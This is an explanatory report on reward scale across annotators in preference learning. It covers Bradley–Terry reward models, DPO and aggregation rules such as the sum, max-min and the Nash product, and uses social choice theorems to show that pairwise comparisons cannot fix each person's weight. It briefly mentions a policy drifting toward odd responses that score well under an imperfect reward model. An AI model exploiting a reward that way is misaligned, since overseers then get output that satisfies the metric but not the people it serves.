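# Reward scale across annotators in preference learning: what comparisons cannot reveal and how it decides whose preferences count

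## How comparisons from many people become one training signal

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model using people's judgements about its answers. Usually, a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect these choices from many people, fit a numerical score to them, and then train the model to produce responses that score well. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

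A single comparison shows which option a person prefers. Many comparisons also show how consistently that person chooses, but not how strong their preferences are on a scale shared with other people. This hardly matters when people agree, but when they disagree, any method that produces a single model has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. The result often depends on the reward scale, the positive factor by which one person's scores can be multiplied without changing what that person prefers.

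### Collecting the comparisons

Each comparison involves a prompt, two responses and an annotator, meaning a person whose judgements are used in training. In Anthropic's early work, which Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, annotators talked with the model and rated their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The reward model was trained only on which reply they preferred. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models, also accepts ties. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses, then split the ranking into pairs. In all of these designs, annotators choose the response they think is better, which need not be correct.

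### From choices to a reward model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for the two responses, and u_i(x, y) for annotator i's utility, that is, how good annotator i finds response y on whatever scale would be right for comparing people. The probability that annotator i picks y over y′ is then

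P_i(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( β_i [u_i(x, y) − u_i(x, y′)] ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β_i describes how closely annotator i's choices follow their utility. At β_i = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β_i grows they pick the better response almost every time. If the product inside the brackets is 0, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. A product of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance, a product of 2 about 88%, and a product of 3 about 95%.

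Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a more restrictive version in which everyone shares one reward and only β differs. They add that using a single β per person is a simplification, since the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and careless on others. In this report, both the utilities and the β_i may differ between people. They enter the formula only as the product β_i u_i, which is the annotator's fitted reward up to an added constant. This reward is measured in noise units, so a gap of 1 means that the annotator picks the better response about 73% of the time.

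Standard training drops the subscript i altogether. The developer assumes one reward r(x, y) for everybody and looks for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing the loss

L(r) = − Σ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. A comparison on which r puts the chosen response 2 units ahead adds only 0.13 to the loss. If r puts it 2 units behind, the same comparison adds 2.13. When many annotators judge one pair of responses and a share p of them choose y, a model free to score each response separately will settle on a gap of log(p / (1 − p)). So a 73% majority becomes a gap of about 1, and an even split becomes a gap of 0.

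In practice, a reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by a small component that returns a single number. If developers train only that component, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses being compared. Because developers fit a function rather than a table of scores, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has read.

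### From the reward model to the tuned model

The language model under training is a policy: for each prompt x it gives a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. Developers could simply push the policy towards the highest reward. The reward model is only an estimate, though, and a policy under that much pressure tends to drift towards odd responses that score well and read badly. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point π_0, normally the model as it stood before preference tuning:

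maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − τ KL( π ‖ π_0 ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL coefficient τ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for this coefficient, and some write β for its inverse. Neither has anything to do with the annotator's β_i.)

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

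π(y | x) = π_0(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / τ ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this distribution q. A line of algebra turns the objective for a given prompt into τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its largest when π equals q. Real training, often with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization, only approximates this optimum.

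Tuning multiplies the starting odds of y against y′ by exp((r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / τ). With a reward gap of 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when τ = 1 and 7.4 when τ = 0.5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so with one reward model, the developer can correct for the overall size of the rewards by adjusting τ. But adjusting τ cannot correct a sum of several people's rewards in which one person's numbers are too large relative to another's.

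Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same optimum and solves for the reward, which equals τ log(π(y | x) / π_0(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels and the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

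### Pooled, aggregated and personalized training

The sections since the Bradley–Terry formula have treated all comparisons as if one person had made them. Training a model this way is called pooled training, and it is standard practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling makes annotators interchangeable, so the fit treats disagreement between them as noise around a shared truth. Projects that collect several votes on each pair often discard the vote margin as well. According to Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, existing methods train on a 3-to-2 vote exactly as they train on a 5-to-0 vote.

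A developer who knows which annotator made which comparison can instead fit a reward r_i for each annotator and combine the rewards afterwards. An early treatment is that of Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. One annotator rarely supplies enough comparisons to train a reward model from nothing, so Park and colleagues let everyone share a common representation of the responses and give each person a short list of weights on it. Then comes an aggregation rule, a rule that turns several people's rewards into one choice of response or policy. Three rules recur in this literature:

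- The sum picks the option with the largest total reward, Σ_i r_i.
- The max-min objective picks the option whose worst-off annotator has the highest reward, min_i r_i.
- The Nash product picks the option with the largest product of rewards, Π_i r_i, and needs every reward to be non-negative.

Aggregation rules can disagree about which option is best, though how far each rule depends on the scale of individual rewards is a separate question. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population split evenly over three options. Half the people give A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half give them 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair comes out even, so the pooled reward model cannot single out B as the compromise. When the two groups' rewards are kept separate, max-min and the Nash product both choose B. The sum still produces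 a tie because each option totals 1, so keeping the rewards separate helps only if the aggregation rule uses the information about who wants what.

The remaining option is not to combine people's preferences at all. In personalized training, each user gets their own policy or a shared model that adapts to them. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, learns a small set of input vectors for each participant, which steer one shared language model towards that participant's preferences. Personalization largely avoids the problem of relative scale. If one user's rewards are twice as large as they should be, only that user's policy moves too far from the starting model. But personalization doesn't help when a single answer has to serve everyone, as with a model's default behaviour or a rule about what it will refuse.

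### Annotator identities in public datasets

Aggregation and most personalization require data that links each comparison to the person who made it, or at least to their group. Much of the public data lacks this link. According to *PEARL* (2026), a paper on learning users' preferences as they change, Chatbot Arena's votes are anonymous, with no persistent user identity, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, among the most widely used, has no user identity either. HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, has several annotations for each item but no annotator identifiers, so Huang and colleagues had to use each annotation's position in the record as a stand-in for the annotator.

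MultiPref, one of the exceptions, has 10,461 pairs of responses and identifies all 227 of its annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each pair has four judgements, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The average is roughly 184 judgements per annotator, but some annotators labelled very few pairs. *RE-PO* (2025) used the identifiers to estimate each annotator's reliability separately.

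PRISM is the other dataset that researchers use most for this purpose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Each rating carries a pseudonymous identifier and links to the participant's profile. In a comparison, the response that the participant rated higher is the preferred one. Community Alignment, a newer and much larger dataset, has 233,319 comparisons from five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, designed it so that each annotator contributes many conversations and some prompts have judgments from at least ten annotators.

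Fitting a reward to each annotator requires enough data from each person as well as an identifier. OpenAssistant, a volunteer-built open dataset, identifies its users, but *PEARL* reports a median of fewer than five contributions per user, which is too few to fit much of a reward.

### Two annotators who disagree

Suppose we know which annotator made each comparison and have plenty of comparisons from each. Ana and Ben judge replies to people who ask for help with a difficult email. Ana picks a short reply over a long one 95 times in 100, while Ben picks the long one 73 times in 100. Ana's fitted reward is about 3 noise units higher for the short reply, and Ben's is about 1 noise unit higher for the long one.

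The developer wants the policy that maximizes the sum of their utilities, with τ = 1 and a starting model that produces the two replies equally often. Each fitted reward is the product of β_i and u_i, so the developer must decide how much of it is utility. The table shows three ways to split the product.

| What might be true | Ana's utility gap and β | Ben's utility gap and β | Short replies after tuning |
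|---|---|---|---|
| Ana cares more, and both choose with equal care | 3 for short, β = 1 | 1 for long, β = 1 | 88% |
| Both care equally, and Ana chooses more carefully | 1 for short, β = 3 | 1 for long, β = 1 | 50% |
| Ben cares more but chooses hastily | 1 for short, β = 3 | 2 for long, β = ½ | 27% |

All three rows predict the same choices from Ana and the same choices from Ben. A developer who adds up the fitted rewards as they stand gets the first row, which is right only if Ana's consistency comes from caring more rather than reading more carefully. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimates of 3 and 1 more precise, but would not show which row is right.

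## What one person's choices reveal about the size of their preferences

Ana's 95 short replies in 100 fit a utility gap of 3 with β = 1, and they fit a gap of 1 with β = 3 just as well. The same goes for any annotator and any set of comparisons. To prove it, choose a positive number c, multiply annotator i's utilities by c, and divide their rationality parameter by c. The probability of picking y over y′ becomes

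σ( (β_i / c) [c u_i(x, y) − c u_i(x, y′)] ) = σ( β_i [u_i(x, y) − u_i(x, y′)] ),

which is what it was before. Since every choice probability stays the same, so does the probability of any dataset the annotator could produce.

The product β_i u_i, by contrast, is identifiable apart from an added constant: if the model is correct, unlimited data would determine it. Each choice rate p corresponds to exactly one gap in fitted reward, log(p / (1 − p)), because the logistic function is strictly increasing. But the data don't show how to split that gap into β_i and a difference in utility. A 73% choice rate could come from β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, or from β = 0.1 and a utility gap of 10. In the second case, the annotator cares ten times as much and chooses with ten times as much noise.

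One way to model an annotator's choice is to add a random error to the utility of each response and have the annotator pick the response with the larger total. Multiplying all the utilities and errors by ten doesn't change which response the annotator picks. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the Bradley–Terry model from errors of this kind and note that the utilities can absorb the constants that describe the errors' spread.

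Each annotator has their own c, so n annotators have n free factors. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number has the same effect on a sum as lowering τ, so only n − 1 relative scales remain to be set. The 227 annotators in MultiPref have 226 relative scales, and another million comparisons would not determine any of them. A developer who wants a combined reward has to choose these scales, whether by using the fitted rewards unchanged or by rescaling them, as some versions of variational preference learning do.

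Most researchers choose β without discussing it. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), earlier work often leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixes it by rule of thumb. Estimating β requires outside knowledge of the utilities, such as a reward the researchers specified themselves, or an assumption that everyone shares one utility.

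Full rankings do not separate β_i from u_i either. The usual model for rankings, Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks a favourite from the whole set, then from what is left, and so on. Each choice follows the same logistic pattern, so β_i and u_i again appear only as a product.

### Four gaps that are easy to confuse

The missing scale is one of four things that a set of comparisons can leave open.

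| What is missing | Example | Would more comparisons supply it? | Effect on a sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant for each person | Add 5 to all of Ana's rewards | No | None, since every response gains 5 |
| A constant for each prompt | Add 5 to Ana's rewards for every answer to one prompt | Only comparisons across prompts | None, since the policy chooses among answers to one prompt |
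| The scale | Multiply all of Ana's rewards by 5 | No | Ana counts five times as much |
| Precision | Estimate a gap of 1.6 when the true gap is 3 | Yes | Ana counts for too little until more data arrive |

Adding a constant to every reward leaves Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged, because they depend only on reward differences. Multiplying the rewards changes those differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, confuses the two when it says that dependence on reward differences leads to "making the reward scale-free". The survey's formula has no β, so doubling the rewards would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. The scale is free only when β is unknown.

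The constant for each prompt is unknown because annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt. We might know that Ana prefers one answer about taxes to another, and one recipe to another, without knowing whether she likes the preferred recipe more than the preferred tax answer. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in this restriction and argue for comparisons across prompts. Such comparisons would leave only one unknown constant per person, but they would not reveal the scale.

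Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy here, because the reward is for a whole response and the policy must always give one. A constant can matter in tasks that end on success or failure, because their length varies. For such tasks, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two reward functions that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences but have different best policies. For example, if each extra step earns a bonus, the best policy may be to prolong the task.

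### When someone always makes the same choice

More data should close the gap in precision, unlike the other gaps. But while data are limited, imprecision can be hard to tell from a difference in scale. Suppose an annotator faces the same kind of pair k times and picks the same response every time. If the rewards of the two responses differ by d, the log-likelihood of these choices is k log σ(d), which keeps rising as d grows. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is therefore infinite.

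Developers avoid infinite rewards by penalizing large values, or by stopping training early, which has a similar effect. With a penalty of d²/2, the estimate is the d that maximizes

k log σ(d) − d²/2.

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = k / (1 + e^d). The solution is about 0.40 for one choice, 1.63 for ten and 3.36 for a hundred. The annotator is perfectly consistent in all three cases, yet the estimated gap after a hundred choices is more than eight times the gap after one.

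If Ana picks the short reply 100 times out of 100 and Ben picks the long one 10 times out of 10, their penalized gaps are 3.36 and 1.63. These gaps favor opposite replies, so the short reply comes out ahead by 1.73. With τ and the starting model as before, the tuned model gives the short reply 85% of the time. It favors Ana's choice only because she supplied more labels. Changing the penalty has much the same effect as changing the number of labels. With a penalty of λd²/2, the gap d depends only on k/λ, where k is the number of choices, so ten choices under a penalty one-tenth as strong also give 3.36.

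The distortion is much smaller for people who choose less consistently. For someone who picks one response 73 times out of 100, the penalty lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.95, and if they pick it 730 times out of 1,000, the effect is negligible. The estimated scale therefore depends most on the penalty for the most consistent annotators. Their choices are also the least informative about β. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the researcher assumes.

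In practice, as Sun and colleagues point out, a typical dataset compares each response with only one other, once. The k choices stand for a pattern across different pairs, such as always choosing the shorter reply, which the reward model picks up because the pairs have something in common. *ResponseRank* makes the same point about ordinary training, where all information about preference strength comes from how the model generalizes between comparisons. The scale therefore depends partly on how far the model generalizes.

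Many statistical models for individuals pull each person's estimate towards the population average instead of towards zero. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a study of consumer choice, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) warn that overcoming this pull may take a very large amount of data per person. An annotator with unusual tastes and few labels will therefore look more typical than they are.

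A different loss function can remove the dependence on k. Raheja and Pochhi describe identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that researchers designed because DPO tends to overfit when preferences are deterministic. IPO penalizes the squared distance between the reward gap and a target of 1. For an annotator who always makes the same choice, the best gap is then 1 whether there are ten labels or a thousand. But the designer chooses that target, so it doesn't measure how much the annotator cares.

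### What the logistic form adds

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, comparisons reveal the relative sizes of one person's preferences. Dividing one of Ana's fitted reward gaps by another cancels her scale β, so we can learn, for example, that she cares three times as much about brevity as about tone. But the ratio depends on the curve that converts choice rates into gaps.

The table shows this for three curves, each scaled so that a 73% choice rate is a gap of 1. The normal curve comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, in which errors follow a normal distribution. The linear curve follows from IPO's squared loss. If an annotator picks a response with frequency p, the best-fitting gap before scaling is 2p − 1.

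| Choice rate | Logistic | Normal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

All three curves put the gaps in the same order. They disagree about the ratios, especially for near-unanimous choices.

In principle, data can test the curve, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that she picks A over C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. Measuring her rate of picking A over C with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 4,000 judgments of that pair. The average MultiPref annotator made less than a twentieth of that number of comparisons across all pairs, so the choice between these two curves is effectively an assumption.

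The logistic and normal models also assume that choice rates depend only on how far apart two options lie on a person's utility scale. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on testing models of random choice, considers the alternative that some pairs are harder to compare than others. An annotator might choose easily between two jokes but waver between two long legal arguments that are hard to follow, even if the choice between the arguments matters far more to them. If so, even the ratio of one person's utility gaps, as inferred from choice rates, is unreliable. The paper's evidence is somewhat reassuring, because differences between individuals alone explain the observed departures from the simpler models well. A single utility scale may therefore describe one annotator better than pooled data would suggest.

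### The same problem in econometrics

Econometricians met this problem in data on what people buy and how they travel. Their models score each option by weighting attributes such as price and travel time, then convert the scores into choice probabilities with a logistic formula. People can differ in taste, by putting different relative weights on the attributes. They can also differ in scale, so that all of one person's weights are larger than another's. The usual explanation is that the person with larger weights chooses with less noise.

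In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a way to compare two groups that guards against mistaking noise for taste. The analyst first lets all of one group's weights be larger by a common factor, then tests whether tastes differ. But treating the common factor as noise assumes that neither group cares more about everything. Methods that estimate β_i under a shared utility make the same assumption about annotators.

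Fiebig and colleagues (2010) later tried to separate scale from taste for individuals, using a model that gives each person a random scale factor as well as random tastes. They fitted it to ten choice experiments, on subjects ranging from medical procedures to pizza delivery. In all ten, models with a scale factor did better than the usual model without one on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. Scale also seemed to matter more in choices about medical care and mobile phones than in choices about pizza, holidays or charge cards, which the researchers tentatively attributed to complexity. They acknowledged, however, that choice data do not identify the size of the noise. The data cannot show whether one person's choices are less noisy than another's or that person's weights are all proportionately larger.

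Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accepted that people differ in scale but argued that these models cannot isolate those differences. Only the product of scale and taste enters the likelihood, so an analyst who estimates the two separately is assuming a more flexible distribution for the product. Hess and Rose attributed the better fit to this flexibility and did not take it as evidence that the model had separated scale from taste.

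An example in Hess and Train's *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017) shows why. Suppose that among people buying appliances, the weight on rebates and the weight on cheap financing have a correlation of 0.3. Differences in noise would raise the correlation, because they enlarge or shrink both weights together, and so would a general liking for discounts. A dislike of borrowing would lower it if people who avoid loans want rebates instead. The correlation can be estimated from the data, but the contribution of each cause cannot. Hess and Train conclude that many published claims to have estimated differences in scale are incorrect.

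This seems mathematically right to me, and it matters in practice. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt used two choice experiments to show that reported parameters change with arbitrary normalization decisions.

For many purposes, econometricians need only the product. They can use it to predict what people will choose and to estimate how much money someone would give up to save a minute of travel, since that amount is a ratio of two of the same person's weights. Comparing people is harder. Suppose a richer traveller will pay twice as much as a poorer one to save a minute. Money may matter half as much to the richer traveller while a minute matters equally to both, or money may matter equally to both while a minute matters twice as much to the richer one. The richer traveller's utilities are all twice as large in the second account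 as in the first. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, notes that analysts can tell such accounts apart only by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. A planner who adds up utilities would value the two travellers' minutes equally under the first account, but would value the richer traveller's minute twice as much under the second.

### When an unknown scale matters

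*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to decide whether gaps like these are a problem. It groups all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If every reward function in the group leads to the same result in some application, the ambiguity is harmless for that application.

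They work out the groups for several kinds of data about sequences of actions. For complete sequences, the results are as follows.

| Data | What stays unknown about a sequence's total reward |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with logistic noise | An added constant |
| Comparisons without noise | At least an added constant and the scale |
| Choices between lotteries over sequences | An added constant and the scale |

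The top row leaves no freedom in the scale because Skalse and colleagues treat β as a known number. If β is unknown, the scale becomes free again, consistent with the proof above. They also stress that what noisy comparisons reveal depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data. Under those conditions, a person who sometimes errs reveals more about their reward than one who never does, because the error rate indicates the size of the gap in reward between the options.

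Choices between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of a person's preferences without relying on the logistic curve. Suppose Ana values gambles by their expected utility. If she is indifferent between response B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B's utility for her is halfway between those of A and C. Repeating this with other gambles would place every response on her scale, but it would not show how large her scale is compared with Ben's.

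With only one reward function, its scale hardly matters, because the policy with the highest reward stays the same if every reward doubles. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which is enough for picking the best of several candidates.

When rewards are summed over several people, however, changing one person's scale can change which response has the larger total, even though everyone's choices stay the same. Ana and Ben's two replies are an example.

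## Which aggregation rules depend on each person's scale

The example with Ana and Ben had only two replies, so no reply could be a compromise. The next example has three annotators and three candidate policies: A always replies briefly, B always replies at length, and C replies at medium length. The table gives the annotators' fitted rewards in noise units, with each person's least favourite policy set at zero.

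| | A (short) | B (long) | C (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Annotator 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Annotator 1 almost never picks a long reply over a short one. The other two pick the long reply over the short one 73% of the time. Annotator 2 likes medium replies nearly as much as long ones, while annotator 3 likes them only slightly more than short ones.

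If the developer adds the rewards as they stand, A gets 6, B gets 2 and C gets 5, so A wins. But suppose the developer multiplies annotator 1's rewards by a weight w before adding. The totals become 6w for A, 2 for B and 4w + 1 for C, and the winner depends on w:

- Below w = 1/4, B wins.
- Between 1/4 and 1/2, C wins.
- Above 1/2, A wins.

The correct weight w depends on how carefully annotator 1 chooses. If β = 1 for the other two, dividing annotator 1's fitted rewards by β_1 puts everyone's rewards on the scale of utility, so w should be 1/β_1. The policy with the highest total utility is A if β_1 = 1, C if β_1 = 3 and B if β_1 = 5, even though all three values predict the same choices.

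Multiplying everyone's rewards by ten turns the totals into 60w, 20 and 40w + 10, so the thresholds stay at 1/4 and 1/2. But multiplying one person's rewards can change the winner. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) notes this for agents that act over many steps. Here, doubling w from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the winner from B to C, and doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the winner from C to A. The other annotators' scales matter too. At w = 0.3, C beats B by 2.2 to 2, but doubling annotator 3's rewards makes B beat C by 3 to 2.4.

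### What each rule needs to know

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen developed a way to sort aggregation rules by the information they use. We list the changes we could make to people's utilities without losing meaningful information, then check whether the rule still ranks the options in the same order after each change. When more comparisons between people are meaningful, fewer changes belong on the list. The table shows four of the resulting classes.

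| Class | Changes that lose no information | What we can say about two people |
|---|---|---|
| No comparability | Multiply each person's utilities by their own positive factor and add their own constant | Nothing |
| Comparable gains | Multiply everyone's utilities by one common factor and add a separate constant for each person | Ana gains more from a change than Ben loses |
| Comparable levels | Apply one increasing function to everyone's utilities | Ana is worse off than Ben |
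| Comparable gains and levels | Multiply everyone's utilities by one common factor and add one common constant | Both of these |

Pairwise choices put a developer in the top row, because they leave each annotator's scale and zero point unknown.

The sum needs comparable gains, since a separate factor for each person can change its ranking, while separate constants and a common factor cannot. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, when only gains are comparable, a short list of conditions singles out the sum. As Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, restate the result, the sum is the only rule that

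- ranks all the options consistently for every possible set of utilities,
- ranks each pair of options using only people's utilities for that pair,
- treats everyone alike, and
- prefers one option to another whenever everyone does.

Max-min needs comparable levels because it has to identify the worst-off person. The Nash product needs a meaningful zero point for each person but no common scale. Multiplying one person's utilities by 5 multiplies every option's product by 5, so the order stays the same. Ranking rules need only each person's ranking of the options. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it.

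The next table applies these rules to the three annotators.

| Rule | What it needs | Choice at w = 1 | Choice at w = 0.2 | Choice at w = 1 after adding 1 to annotator 1's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Comparable gains | A | B | A |
| Max-min | Comparable levels | C | C | B |
| Nash product | A zero point for each person | C | C | B |
| Borda count | Each person's ranking | B | B | B |

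Max-min depends on annotator 1's scale, although the original rewards don't show it. A and B each leave someone at zero and C does not, so C wins whatever positive number we multiply annotator 1's rewards by. If we first add 1 to annotator 1's rewards, they become 7, 1 and 5, and B wins. Multiplying these new rewards by 0.1 then makes annotator 1 the worst-off person under B, and C wins again.

When both gains and levels are comparable across people, the sum and max-min are available. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that, with at least three people, a few fairness and consistency conditions leave only leximin and rules that agree with the sum except perhaps when totals tie. Leximin is max-min with ties broken by looking at the next-worst-off person.

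### Why knowing each person's relative gaps is not enough

Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice data reveal each person's ranking and the relative sizes of their gaps in reward between options. This extra detail does not make up for the missing comparisons between people.

It doesn't. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no satisfactory rule can work from rankings alone, and Sen extended the result in 1970 to utilities that also show the relative sizes of each person's gaps. In a version that Blackorby and Bossert give, no rule for three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

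- **Complete ranking.** The rule ranks all the options, without cycles, for every possible set of utilities.
- **Independence.** The rule compares two options using only people's utilities for those two.
- **Equal treatment.** Exchanging people's utilities among them makes no difference.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone is better off under one option than another, it ranks higher.
- **No comparability.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.

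A short proof with three people shows where the conditions conflict. In it, (1, 2, 3) stands for an option that gives the three people utilities of 1, 2 and 3.

1. The options (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) contain the same utilities in a different order, so by equal treatment they tie. The first two people prefer (2, 3, 1) and the third prefers (1, 2, 3).
2. By choosing a factor and a constant for each person, we can turn that person's two utilities into any other two numbers in the same order. So any two options must tie if the first two people prefer one and the third prefers the other.
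3. It follows that (3, 3, 0) ties with (2, 2, 2) and also with (1, 1, 1). Then (2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1) must tie with each other, even though everyone is better off under (2, 2, 2).

The argument extends to any number of people. As its second step shows, the extra detail is useless because with only two options, each person has only one gap, and an unknown scale can make that gap any size. A third option would provide a second gap for comparison, but under independence the rule cannot use it.

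The trouble remains if we replace equal treatment with a requirement that small changes in utility never cause sudden jumps in the ranking. Blackorby and Bossert report that the only rules left then follow one fixed person's preferences and ignore everyone else's.

Any training objective that gives each policy a score ranks the policies completely and without cycles, so the developer has to give up one of the other conditions. Adding fitted rewards violates the last condition because it treats noise units as comparable between people. The Borda count violates independence because the points that separate B from C can depend on where people rank A. Rescaling each person's rewards by the range between their best and worst options also violates independence.

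With only two options, none of this arises. A majority vote satisfies every condition, though it ignores how strongly people feel.

### Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He considered preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome. A language model's policy is a lottery in this sense, since it assigns a probability to each response. Harsanyi assumed that every person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then take the form

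W(x) = Σ_i w_i u_i(x) + constant.

W can depend only on people's utilities, because society has to be indifferent whenever everyone is. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, and society's W must also be the average of its two values. The same holds for weighted averages at any other odds. Only weighted sums plus a constant preserve all these averages, so W must have that form. If society also prefers any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, the weights can be chosen to be positive.

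But the theorem does not determine the weights. We could multiply annotator 1's utilities by 10 and divide w_1 by 10 without changing W for any option, so "equal weights" means something only after we have chosen everyone's scale. In the example, every positive w is compatible with Harsanyi's assumptions, so the theorem gives a reason to use a weighted sum but no reason to prefer A, B or C.

Harsanyi's result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because he considered one fixed set of preferences and did not ask how society's ranking should respond if we rescaled one person's utilities. Arrow and Sen wanted a single rule that works for every set of utilities, so they had to answer that question.

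Sen also objected that utilities describing how someone gambles may not measure how well off that person is. If they don't, Harsanyi's weighted sum might not be a sum of well-being, whatever weights we choose.

### Axioms about a common scale

Researchers in preference learning have borrowed conditions like these to justify their aggregation rules, and some of the conditions mention scale by name. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, an earlier version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, list six axioms for combining people's utilities. One is independence of common scale: if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, the ranking should not change. For positive utilities, the axioms lead to a family of rules with one parameter, α:

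- for 0 < α ≤ 1, maximize Σ_i u_i^α;
- for α = 0, maximize Π_i u_i, the Nash product;
- for α < 0, maximize −Σ_i u_i^α.

At α = 1 the rule is the ordinary sum. Lower values of α give more priority to people with low utility, and the rule approaches leximin as α goes to negative infinity.

Changing the common scale does not affect any rule in the family, but changing one person's scale affects most of them. Multiplying one person's utilities by c multiplies that person's term in the sum by c^α, so doubling their utilities multiplies their weight by 2^α.

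| α | Effect of doubling one person's utilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | Weight doubles |
| 1/2 | Weight rises by 41% |
| 0 | No effect |
| −1 | Weight halves |

With negative α, inflating someone's rewards reduces their influence, because the rule treats that person as already well off. With α = 1/2, the thresholds in the three-annotator example move from 1/4 and 1/2 to about 0.11 and 8.9. The medium replies win for a much wider range of w, but the outcome still depends on annotator 1's scale.

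In the family of rules that Zhong and colleagues study, only the Nash product is unaffected by each person's scale, and only the sum is unaffected by each person's zero point. No rule in the family has both properties, as the impossibility theorem would lead us to expect. They also consider a version of the Nash product that first subtracts each person's lowest reward for the prompt. This removes the dependence on zero points, but a person's lowest reward depends on which responses are available, so the rule no longer satisfies independence.

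Park and colleagues replace the scale axiom with translation independence, which concerns adding constants. Their rules maximize

(1/α) log( (1/n) Σ_i exp(α r_i) ),

where n is the number of people. At α = 0 the formula becomes the average reward, and as α falls without limit it approaches the lowest reward. (Positive values of α favor unequal rewards, which conflicts with another of their axioms.)

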